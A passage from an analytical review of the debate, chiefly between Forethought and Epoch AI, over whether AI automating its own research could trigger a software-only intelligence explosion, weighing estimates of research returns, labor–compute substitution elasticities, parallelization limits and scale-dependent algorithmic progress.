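All four medians are above 1, the threshold when σ is above 1. Only the estimate for SAT solvers exceeds 2, the Cobb–Douglas threshold at a compute share of one-half. That estimate has a weak basis, because its doubling time combines a general remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law. In each field, the statistical model was fitted to a single overall efficiency gain, so the results also depend on its assumptions. One assumption was that ideas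 do not get easier to find, so these estimates can't be used to test whether φ is above 1.

Erdil and colleagues had 255 efficiency measurements and daily input data for the chess program Stockfish. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, whereas dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. Their estimate also implies a φ of about 0.52, well below 1. But the input was the number of test runs on the project's shared testing platform, which is closer to experimental compute than to labor. Erdil and colleagues add that promising periods may attract more testing, which would make the data misleading about how much testing contributes.

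More generally, a count of authors leaves out the growth of compute. If experimental compute grew faster than the number of authors, total research effort did too, and the true r is lower than the estimate. Erdil and colleagues note that such measures can omit growth in experimental compute.

Forethought starts from the same estimates. It adds a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, which it gets by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. It then raises its estimate because improvements such as better prompting multiply the gains from better training, and because new capabilities matter as well as lower costs. Each adjustment could double r. Its best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

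Forethought illustrates the threshold with an example in which AI researchers write papers and labor is the only input. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (r of about 0.6), successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (r of about 1.7), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Even below the threshold, progress can be fast for a while. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in a year.

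Because past progress happened while compute was growing, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. It chose this range by judgment, but Cobb–Douglas gives exactly the same range with a compute share of one-half, where AI labor contributes half of the full return. With a compute share of two-thirds, the range would be about 0.3 to 1.3. If σ is below 1, no single reduction is enough, because ε keeps falling as labor grows. The effective return, r × ε, therefore eventually drops below 1 even if it starts above 1.

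Cunningham and colleagues calibrate r to about 1, near the bottom of Forethought's original range. Together, the estimates suggest that an explosion is possible if labor substitutes well for compute, but rather unlikely under Cobb–Douglas unless r is at the high end. The estimates are too uncertain to support a firmer conclusion.

### Limits on parallel work

The growth equation treats λ as a constant, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same factor whether a company has a thousand researchers or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

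Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the means of using them in parallel, then limits effective research input. This has the same form as the Leontief function, but the limit applies to labor and compute together. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten an experiment whose later steps depend on its earlier ones.

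The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves once AI has automated research. If it keeps up with research inputs, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than inputs but faster than the technology the research advances, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

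Trammell doesn't claim the limit will bind soon. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. This could allow a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work at once. Individual systems may also develop better judgment, which would speed up research without adding workers. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied human team.

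No one has measured this limit well. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period and observing when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the limit can move. Keeping the period fixed helps to separate the inefficiency of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

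The wait for each new AI system also limits how fast progress can accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the arrival of a successor that uses it for research. Its reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Gains amplify themselves when this number is above 1. But if it is 1.5, a small gain can grow by a factor of at most about 1.5 per development cycle, however much research a company does in the meantime. Faster amplification requires shorter cycles, and Forethought expects companies to shorten them. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute.

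### Steady growth in compute

Companies would keep buying chips during automation, and Forethought concludes that this makes an intelligence explosion more likely than its fixed-hardware analysis implies. That doesn't follow if physical compute grows at a steady rate. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Steady growth in physical compute therefore raises the growth rate of effective compute by a constant amount, but doesn't make that rate increase over time.

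Steady compute growth speeds up research but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If experimental and inference compute both double every year in the earlier example with φ = 0.6, λ = 1 and σ = 0.7, labor still outgrows experimental compute, so research effort eventually grows only as fast as experimental compute does. Efficiency then settles at 2.5 doublings a year. This rapid progress continues as long as compute keeps growing, but it doesn't accelerate. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, more compute, money or staff can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify themselves. He concludes that fast progress alone is not evidence of an explosion, and that a self-amplifying process may at first look like ordinary growth.

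Compute growth could still matter indirectly. Forethought suggests that each new scale of hardware may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries. If so, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster once hardware stopped growing, and continued hardware growth would keep r higher.

The condition also changes if AI progress accelerates compute growth, for example by raising the revenue that pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic loops to their condition, so the software loop no longer has to exceed the threshold alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive, and output in the model reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation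 spreads quickly enough. Such an explosion would depend on investment and production outside the AI companies' own research, so it would no longer be software-only.

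## The argument from other industries, and the replies

Whether automated research can keep accelerating depends largely on whether σ is below 1. In early 2025 nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but economists had spent decades estimating how well labor and capital replace each other in other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used one of those estimates to argue that a software-only explosion is unlikely. Forethought soon replied with reasons why AI research should differ from a factory.

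### Epoch AI's argument

In their Epoch AI post, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue more broadly that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that the heads of AI companies overrate research and development. The feedback loop in AI research is a possible exception, so they had to address it. They grant that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not.

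But research also needs data, and in AI the data come from experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, AI researchers can speed up progress only until they run short of compute. After that, they need more chips. AI could speed up chip production too, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in much of the wider economy.

How far efficiency can rise before this happens depends on σ. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It cites a σ of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, and says that at that value any software-only singularity would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold.

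The post also points out that people have long been automating research with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools, and that the benefits have been marginal. It acknowledges that this is evidence about how well research tasks replace one another (τ in the notation used here), and offers little direct evidence about how well thinking replaces experiments (σ). The evidence also dates from before AI wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic.

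Epoch AI acknowledges that this argument is weak. It can't rule out that σ is 1 or more in AI research, and concludes only that an explosion is unlikely by default. So the argument mostly offers a starting assumption for when direct evidence is missing, which is that AI research probably resembles the rest of the economy.

### What the manufacturing estimate measured

The figure of 0.7 comes from a 2014 version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, later published as Oberfield and Raval (2021). The published range for US manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, so 0.7 is the end most favorable to an explosion. The estimate also fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007.

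Oberfield and Raval used censuses that each covered more than 180,000 factories. Wages differ across the United States, while machinery costs roughly the same everywhere, so they could compare how factories in high-wage and low-wage areas combine labor and machinery. Where wages are 10% higher, a typical factory uses only about 3% to 5% more capital per unit of labor, so the elasticity of substitution within a single factory is about 0.3 to 0.5.

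An industry can adjust in a second way. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines gain customers from factories that rely on workers, so the industry as a whole shifts toward capital even if no factory changes its methods. In its simplest form, the formula is

σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ within factories + χ × ε_D

Here χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital, and ε_D measures how readily customers switch between factories when prices change. In manufacturing, χ is only about 0.1 on average. Switching between factories accounts for roughly a third of all substitution and raises the total elasticity to between 0.5 and 0.7.

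Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found wide disagreement, mainly because the studies model technological change differently. If wages rise and companies install more machines, they may be substituting capital for labor, or someone may have invented better machines. Data on inputs and output over time can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions, which is why Oberfield and Raval compared places instead.

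Forethought lists such difficulties as a reason to give the economic estimates less weight. That is fair, but correcting for them doesn't obviously bring σ closer to 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, gathers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. It traces the high average to three problems: journals favor some results over others, some studies rely on differences between countries, and some leave out the equation for how much capital companies choose. After correcting for these problems, the average is 0.3.

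The table converts these figures into speed ceilings, using the formula from the section on production functions and a compute share of one-half.

| Estimate for labor and capital | σ | ρ | Speed ceiling if AI research were the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of published estimates | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512× |
| The same average after corrections | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3× |
| Within single US factories | 0.3 to 0.5 | −2.3 to −1 | 1.3× to 2× |
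| US manufacturing as a whole | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2× to 5× |

Taken literally, the corrected average implies that unlimited AI labor would speed up research by about a third, while the uncorrected one implies that it could speed up research 500-fold. The economic literature favors complements, but we can't tell from it whether the ceiling on the speedup is low enough to matter.

Applying any of these numbers to AI research is also a large extrapolation. The capital they cover is buildings and machines, the labor is mostly production work, and the output is goods. None of the studies measured how well thinking replaces experiments, in AI or in any other science.

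### Would an acceleration end within a factor of ten?

Forethought was unsure how Epoch AI got from 0.7 to "less than an order of magnitude" and tried to reconstruct the argument by calculating how fast research could get. Rounding ρ to −0.4, it found that research could never run more than about six times as fast as today. But Epoch AI's claim was about the total gain in efficiency before the acceleration ends, not the speed of research.

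The growth equation from the previous section gives a closer reconstruction. With fixed compute, progress accelerates only while ε, the output elasticity of labor, is above 1/r, where r is the returns to software research. Suppose σ is 0.7, the compute share is one-half, and labor grows in step with efficiency. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, ε has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so progress still accelerates only if r is above about 3.7, near the top of Forethought's range of 1 to 4. If automation also brings a sudden jump in labor, the acceleration ends sooner.

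So Epoch AI's conclusion follows from its premises for almost any plausible r. But it concerns acceleration, and research could still be several times faster than before for a while. It also depends on σ being as low as 0.7. At σ = 0.83, the lower end of the range Forethought prefers, acceleration lasts beyond a tenfold gain if r is above 2.6.

### Do software and hardware progress move together?

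Epoch AI's evidence from software itself is that, among the areas of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both experimental compute and efficiency, each around three- to fourfold per year. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, sees the pace of software progress as closely matching the pace of hardware growth, both before and after deep learning took over and in other areas of software. He reads this as evidence of complementarity.

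The pattern suggests that compute matters for progress, but every production function in this debate that includes compute would predict that. Under Cobb–Douglas, for example, a field whose compute grows faster also progresses faster. Epoch AI itself says the pattern can't show how far experiments and effort are complements. A promising field may also attract both money for chips and talented people, in which case neither causes the other.

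A low σ doesn't clearly predict the pattern. When inputs are strong complements, progress follows the scarcer one. If compute grows much faster than labor for long enough, labor becomes the scarce input, and progress should then follow labor rather than hardware. For SAT solvers, a match wouldn't be evidence either way, because the software doubling time came partly from Moore's law.

### Giving research time to reorganize

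Forethought argues that most economic estimates are for short periods and that labor replaces capital more easily over longer ones. It cites a 2003 explanation by the economist Charles Jones. If a factory suddenly had twice as many workers and the same equipment, the workers would at first get in each other's way, but over time the owners would find production methods that used the extra workers well. In Jones's model, σ is low in the short run but rises to 1 in the long run, which is consistent with how well Cobb–Douglas describes long-run economic growth.

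Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks, while an economy needs years or decades. An observer might then never see the low short-run value.

This criticism applies only partly to the estimate that Epoch AI used. Wage differences between American regions are very persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so Oberfield and Raval interpret their results as factories' long-run response. When they instead followed individual factories over time, they found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, both far below 1.

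However, these figures assume that the available technology stays the same. Oberfield and Raval also consider what happens when a change in wages leads inventors to develop methods suited to the new mix of inputs. In their model, if σ starts below 1, this raises it, but not above 1. Jones's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect σ to exceed 0.7 for AI research in the long run, but not a reason to expect it to exceed 1, the Cobb–Douglas value.

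It's also unclear that a laboratory could reorganize in days, because it would have to test any new way of doing research. For example, a team that wants to rely on smaller experiments must first check that the results hold at larger scales, and that takes compute.

Forethought uses a deliberately extreme example to show that labor can in principle replace compute completely. With unlimited AI researchers, some could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so run an experiment without any experimental compute. Forethought agrees that this is infeasible. On fixed hardware it would also be self-defeating, because AI researchers run on chips too, and an AI system uses far more computation to do a sum by thinking than a chip uses to do it directly.

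### Smarter and faster researchers

The economic estimates come from changes in the amount of labor relative to capital. In a software explosion, AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Forethought expects compute to limit these gains less than it limits gains from having more researchers, so it raises its estimate of ρ. It cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That exceeds the ceiling of five at σ = 0.7.

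Some of this difference comes from how labor is measured. Oberfield and Raval measure labor by what factories pay for it and adjust local wages for education and experience, so a worker with twice the usual skill counts as roughly twice as much labor. Likewise, we could count a researcher who thinks at ten times the usual speed as ten researchers. The ceiling holds for any amount of labor measured this way, so speed alone does not avoid it.

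Better judgment is different if it lets a researcher learn more from the same amount of compute, by picking more informative tests and stopping hopeless ones early. If every experiment becomes twice as informative, the ceiling doubles, just as it would if compute doubled. This is a stronger argument than one about ρ, because it works even if σ is 0.5. But it requires judgment to keep improving, and there must be some limit to how much anyone can learn from a small training run with noisy results.

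### Using only the routes that need little compute

In a CES function with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits the whole process. Forethought suggests that AI research may instead have several separate routes to progress, only one of which has to work. AI researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the software that organizes a model's work on a task, or use a model's outputs to train its successor. Each route has its own σ, and a laboratory with abundant labor would choose the one where labor helps most.

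In 1955, Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can behave like Cobb–Douglas even when every producer has a Leontief function and so can't substitute one input for another. The economy as a whole can still substitute because customers shift between producers that use different fixed mixes of inputs. A laboratory could likewise substitute labor for compute by moving effort from projects that need a lot of compute to projects that need little.

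Oberfield and Raval's formula shows how large the shift would have to be. With σ = 0.4 within factories, χ = 0.1 and their average of 2.9 for the elasticity that governs reallocation, the industry's σ is 0.65. For it to reach 1 with the other numbers unchanged, χ would have to be 0.24. Oberfield and Raval found that χ was below 0.2 in every manufacturing industry in 1987. AI research projects could plausibly differ more than factories do, since speeding up a small program takes almost no compute, while testing a new way to train the largest models takes a great deal.

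The other number matters just as much. In research, it would describe how well progress on one kind of project makes up for a lack of progress on another. If a model needs both better code and better training data, a laboratory can't put all its effort into code for long, because the training data will soon limit how much the model improves.

The historical record gives this reply little support. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which included some small tests. The team found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that developers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. Forethought could still be right, because human researchers were scarce when they made those discoveries and had little reason to look for ideas that need a lot of thought and little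 compute.

### Are the implied ceilings too low?

Forethought lists its replies in roughly increasing order of importance, and one of the last uses the ceilings as evidence. It had heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15 (σ from 0.45 to 0.87), which would put the ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of the most intelligent AI researchers possible started work today. It finds a factor below 10 implausible and a factor below 30 somewhat implausible. With a compute share of one-half, these factors correspond to a ρ of −0.3 and −0.2, so it concludes that almost all the economic estimates are too low for AI research.

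The reasons come from conversations with people in the field and from thinking about what such researchers could do. Besides getting more from each experiment, they could run smaller ones, come up with better ideas and optimize every part of the software. Most of this has no counterpart in manufacturing. The owners of a washing-machine factory can't learn how to build a better factory by building a tiny one, and they would gain much less from optimizing every step.

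These reasons support a higher ceiling than a factory's, but not the specific values of 10 and 30. The two sides disagree about how large the gain from unlimited labor would be, yet the evidence for ρ is a judgment about that same gain. A skeptic can accept a low ceiling, and Forethought considers that position worth exploring.

The ρ implied by a given ceiling also depends on the compute share, γ. A ceiling of 10 implies a ρ of −0.3 only if γ is one-half. If γ is 0.3, the same ceiling implies a ρ of −0.52, or a σ of 0.66, which is well within the range for manufacturing. If γ is two-thirds, near Ho and Whitfill's estimate from spending, the ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.18. So someone could share Forethought's intuition about speed and still accept Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing if they believed that compute currently contributes less than labor.

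Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If so, the ceiling rises as algorithms become more efficient, and the comparison with factories is much weaker. This raises the separate question of which input is scarce.

### Bob, the lone researcher

An online critic of Forethought's note thought both sides had overlooked an assumption in the ceiling calculation, which starts from today's mix of labor and compute and treats the two as equally important. Suppose an AI company had all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Using the same calculation and the same ρ, Bob would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make research only about four times as fast. Yet existing companies, with ordinary human staff, do research far more than four times as fast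 as Bob.

The formula also implies that a company with today's researchers and a single abacus could speed up its work only about fourfold by switching to modern chips. The critic argued that the calculation could be right for us and wrong for Bob only if labor and compute happened to be in balance today, which would be an astonishing coincidence given how much faster compute has grown than labor.

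The example shows an error in Bob's reasoning, not in the CES function. Bob should not assume a compute share of one-half, because he already has far more compute than he can use. Suppose a real company has 1,000 researchers, a γ of one-half and a σ of 0.7. Bob supplies one ten-thousandth as much labor, and under the same function his progress is about one two-thousandth of the company's. For him, 1% more compute would add only about 0.02% to research effort, so γ at his starting point is 0.02 and his ceiling is about 10,000 rather than four.

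So the objection depends on whether one-half is roughly right for today's companies. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, defended the figure by pointing out that AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and that those researchers keep asking for more compute. If either input were nearly useless at the margin, companies wouldn't pay so much for it. The balance is also less of a coincidence than it looks, because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to rent, and one with Bob's problem would hire someone instead of renting more chips.

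The critic's second argument, from history, is harder to answer. The critic estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom, while research labor at the frontier grew by only three or four. If the two are in balance now, compute must have been extremely scarce relative to labor in 2012. With σ = 0.7 and a ten-thousandfold change in the ratio, 1% more researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.02%, so hiring would have been almost pointless, which is hard to believe. With ρ = −0.2 the figure is 0.14%, which is low but less absurd.

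Davidson found this argument compelling and said it moved him further toward a ρ above −0.2, at least in a model where the second input is simply compute. One reply is that better tools may have made each researcher more productive, so that effective labor grew faster than the number of people. Another is that the price of compute fell enormously over the same years, so companies would have bought much more of it per researcher for almost any σ. Testing the argument requires comparing the change in compute per researcher with the change in prices, using data on what companies actually bought.

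The same critic imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. The critic suggested that this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff all think ten times faster and match OpenAI's best researcher should progress about ten times faster, since it would be odd if the gains stopped at exactly the human level.

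But this symmetry fails under a CES function with σ below 1. At σ = 0.7 and a compute share of one-half, a tenth of the labor makes research 4.2 times slower, while ten times the labor makes it only 2.4 times faster. Returns continue above the human level, but they shrink. Anyone who expects equal factors in both directions has already assumed something close to Cobb–Douglas. The thought experiment is useful mainly because people's intuitions about a slower company are probably better than their intuitions about superintelligence.

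### Forethought's range and its odds of an explosion

Forethought bases its preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, on these replies. Its main report assumed a ρ of 0, which it now thinks was probably a little too high. It expects that compute bottlenecks won't block the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it after efficiency has risen by a few orders of magnitude. It adds that this might happen much sooner or much later.

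It then gives a "very tentative" probability of 10% to 40% that an explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. This requires more than the continued acceleration in Whitfill and Wu's conditions. Efficiency would have to double about 17 times in a year, compared with the two doublings a year that Forethought takes as the recent pace.

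Such a gain is difficult across much of Forethought's preferred range for ρ. In the earlier example, φ = 0.6 and λ = 1, so r is 2.5. If AI labor is unlimited from the first day and ρ = −0.2, research effort stays at 32 times its old level, but ideas keep getting harder to find, and a 100,000-fold gain takes more than five years. To finish within a year, the company would need research effort at about 180 times its old level, which requires a ρ above −0.13. Even at r = 4, the top of Forethought's range, ρ would have to be above −0.18.

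These figures assume that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. On that assumption, an explosion of the size Forethought has in mind must pass through the late stages in which Forethought expects compute to become a bottleneck. The probability of such an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether ρ is very close to zero.

Epoch AI and Forethought may disagree less than their arguments suggest, and Forethought says it isn't sure they disagree about the conclusion at all. Epoch AI calls an explosion unlikely by default, and Forethought's estimate of 10% to 40% is also less than even. An estimate near 10% would be hard to distinguish from Epoch AI's position, but a 40% chance is a risk that governments and companies would have to prepare for.

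## Is the scarce input compute, experiments or large experiments?

Skeptics assume that one essential input stays fixed while labor grows. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Skeptics can answer that researchers mostly need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, and that better algorithms don't let the company run more of those.

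### Doubling efficiency on fixed hardware

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of experimental compute, and its largest training run also takes 1,000 units. Training a small model to a given capability takes 10 units. A near-frontier experiment, at 1% the size of the largest run, also takes 10 units, so the company can run 100 of either. Its researchers then double algorithmic efficiency, A.

| What counts as the input | Before | After A doubles |
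|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Experiments at a fixed capability | 100 | 200 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 100 | 100 |

The number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change because the company also uses the better algorithms in its largest run. That run still takes 1,000 units but now produces a more capable model, and a test at 1% of its size still takes 10 units. Whitfill and Wu, who use this count in an alternative version of their regression, write it as

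E = x × K / K_train

Here K_train is training compute, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, x is 1,000. Algorithmic efficiency multiplies both K and K_train, so it cancels out.

The company could avoid this cancellation by keeping its largest model at the same capability. It could train that model with 500 units, test ideas at 1% of that size for 5 units each, and run 200 tests. Copies of its AI researcher would need less and less compute, but the researcher would not become more capable. The company could later use all the accumulated efficiency to train one much more capable model, but its experiments would not have covered anything near that capability.

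### What each count implies for an explosion

If near-frontier experiments are the input, x is constant and σ is below 1, the condition for an explosion is that φ is above 1, the same as for raw compute.

Suppose instead that the input is the number of experiments at a fixed capability, and that the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labor. Each doubling of A then doubles both inputs, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The speed of progress is proportional to A^(φ + λ), and an explosion requires only that r, the returns to research, be above 1. In the earlier example with φ = 0.6 and λ = 1, efficiency that initially doubles every six months becomes infinite in the model after about 14 months, even if σ is 0.5. With raw compute as the input and the same σ, growth would peak once efficiency had risen 1.5-fold.

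Experiments may not become cheaper as fast as labor, however. Many of them consist of training, while AI researchers use inference compute, and the two kinds of efficiency can improve at different rates. We can represent the cases in between by letting the number of useful experiments grow in proportion to A^s, with s between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually limits research effort, so research effort also grows in proportion to A^s. Progress then keeps accelerating if φ + λs is above 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as

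s > 1/r

If r is 2.5, s must be above 0.4, so each tenfold gain in efficiency must allow at least 2.5 times as many useful experiments. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, they can run more of them only by learning from tests that are smaller relative to the largest run. Over the 100,000-fold gain in Forethought's definition of an explosion, those tests would have to become about 100 times smaller in relative terms, or about 18 times if r is 4 and about 2,200 times if r is 1.5. The dispute about σ is therefore partly about how quickly researchers can learn to work with smaller tests.

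### Did a shortage of large experiments slow past progress?

Forethought argues that the case for near-frontier experiments being a bottleneck "proves too much." Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments had been a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 230 models and found no clear fall in the rate of progress after the Transformer appeared in 2017.

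The number of experiments each company can run may matter more than the world total, because companies keep many results secret and each depends mainly on its own. A company that spends a hundred times as much on its final run can also spend a hundred times as much on tests. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute spending on final training runs. If all the rest had gone to experiments, it would have paid for about 900 tests, each costing 1% as much as those final runs.

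More labor could also have made up for fewer large experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates that work out to about 3.7-fold a year for leading laboratories' compute and 2.3-fold for their labor. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If experimental compute grew as fast as the laboratories' total, then by a rough calculation the number of near-frontier experiments at a typical laboratory fell by 43% over five years, while its labor grew 70-fold.

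The table shows what would have happened to research effort under two assumptions. In one column, labor and near-frontier experiments mattered equally at the start. In the other, experiments were plentiful and researchers scarce, so 1% more experiments would have added only 0.1% to research effort.

| σ | ρ | Change in research effort if γ started at 0.5 | Change if γ started at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
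| 0.5 | −1 | 1.1× | 5.3× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 3.6× | 33× |
| 1 | 0 | 6.3× | 43× |

Ideas also got harder to find over those years. If φ is 0.6 and λ is 1, keeping efficiency tripling every year would have taken nine times as much research effort by the end as at the start. With σ = 0.5 and equal starting weights, research effort would have risen by only 14%, so efficiency growth should have dropped by almost 90%. A drop that large would probably have shown up even in the noisy estimates of algorithmic progress. Forethought's argument is therefore strong against anyone who combines a low σ with equal starting weights.

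A skeptic can avoid this objection by assuming that researchers were the scarce input five years ago. With σ = 0.5 and a starting γ of 0.1, growth would have slowed by about 40%, which the data might not show. But experiments would now be so scarce that 1% more labor would add only 0.07% to research effort, which is hard to reconcile with the salaries that AI companies pay.

Growth in total compute may also explain why progress continued while near-frontier experiments became rarer. In an essay for Epoch AI responding to Forethought, Henry Josephson, a member of the University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances, argues that the meaning of a "small" experiment has changed. A test on dozens or hundreds of modern chips is small next to a frontier training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago and is probably large enough to show which ideas will work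 at scale. If he is right, the absolute size of a test matters more than its size relative to the largest run. Progress would then have relied on growth in compute, which stops in a software-only scenario.

### How much of the measured progress came from scale

The historical argument also assumes that researchers kept finding better algorithms, which is less certain than it looks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to individual innovations. They made the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs that Epoch AI uses, and have since revised their figures.

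They trained an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer without four improvements introduced after 2017. They trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and fitted a curve showing how its prediction error falls as training compute grows. Some error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times more compute reduces the rest by about 19% for the modern Transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

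This small difference in slope makes the Transformer's advantage grow with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. The fitted curves imply that the advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. By contrast, the modern and retro Transformers have almost the same slope, so the later improvements help about equally across scales.

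Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 calculations. They estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. The switch to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 calculations, all the innovations combined might give only a 20-fold gain. A developer who stayed at that amount of compute would have seen efficiency double about every two and a half years, instead of every 11 months.

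The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm researchers use as the baseline. If a series of ever larger models all use the same modern design, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary modern Transformers.

This weakens the "proves too much" argument. As long as training runs kept growing, measured efficiency could have kept rising for years after discoveries became rare. A shortage of near-frontier experiments might therefore have slowed research without visibly affecting the statistics.

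Besides limiting experiments, fixed hardware limits the size of the final training run, and some innovations are worth less in a smaller run. Epoch AI argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion overstate r because they attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort. The value of better data depends less on the size of the run, which may explain why capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

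Scale-dependent algorithms could either slow an explosion or help it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, rather than every 7, if training runs had stayed at 10^18 calculations. That suggests slower progress on fixed hardware. But if each new scale of compute makes new ideas workable, past progress may be a poor guide to what remains to be found. If an explosion began after another large increase in hardware, automated researchers might find many algorithms that would be useless today.

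### Multi-query attention and other innovations that depend on scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago team, separates innovations that help at every scale from those whose main benefits require a lot of compute. Multi-query attention is one of its examples of the second kind. A Transformer has many attention heads, components that pick out the relevant parts of earlier text. Each head normally stores its own data about that text. In multi-query attention, the heads share most of this data, which saves a great deal of memory.

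Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the technique. At about 50 million parameters, the standard model needed only 67% as much compute as the modified one to reach the same performance. At about 110 million parameters, it needed 93% as much. For sparse attention, in which the model uses only part of the earlier text, the figure rose from 52% to 96%. A laboratory that tested only the smaller models would have had good reason to reject both techniques.

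Two sizes can't establish a trend, though, and neither technique beat the standard model even at the larger size. Multi-query attention is also weak evidence that discoveries require large experiments. It mainly helps when running models, and the 2019 paper that introduced it had already measured a drop from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in the time the text-generating part of the model needed for each token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers can calculate the memory savings for a larger model without training one. The technique became more valuable as models grew, but researchers didn't need a huge training run to discover it.

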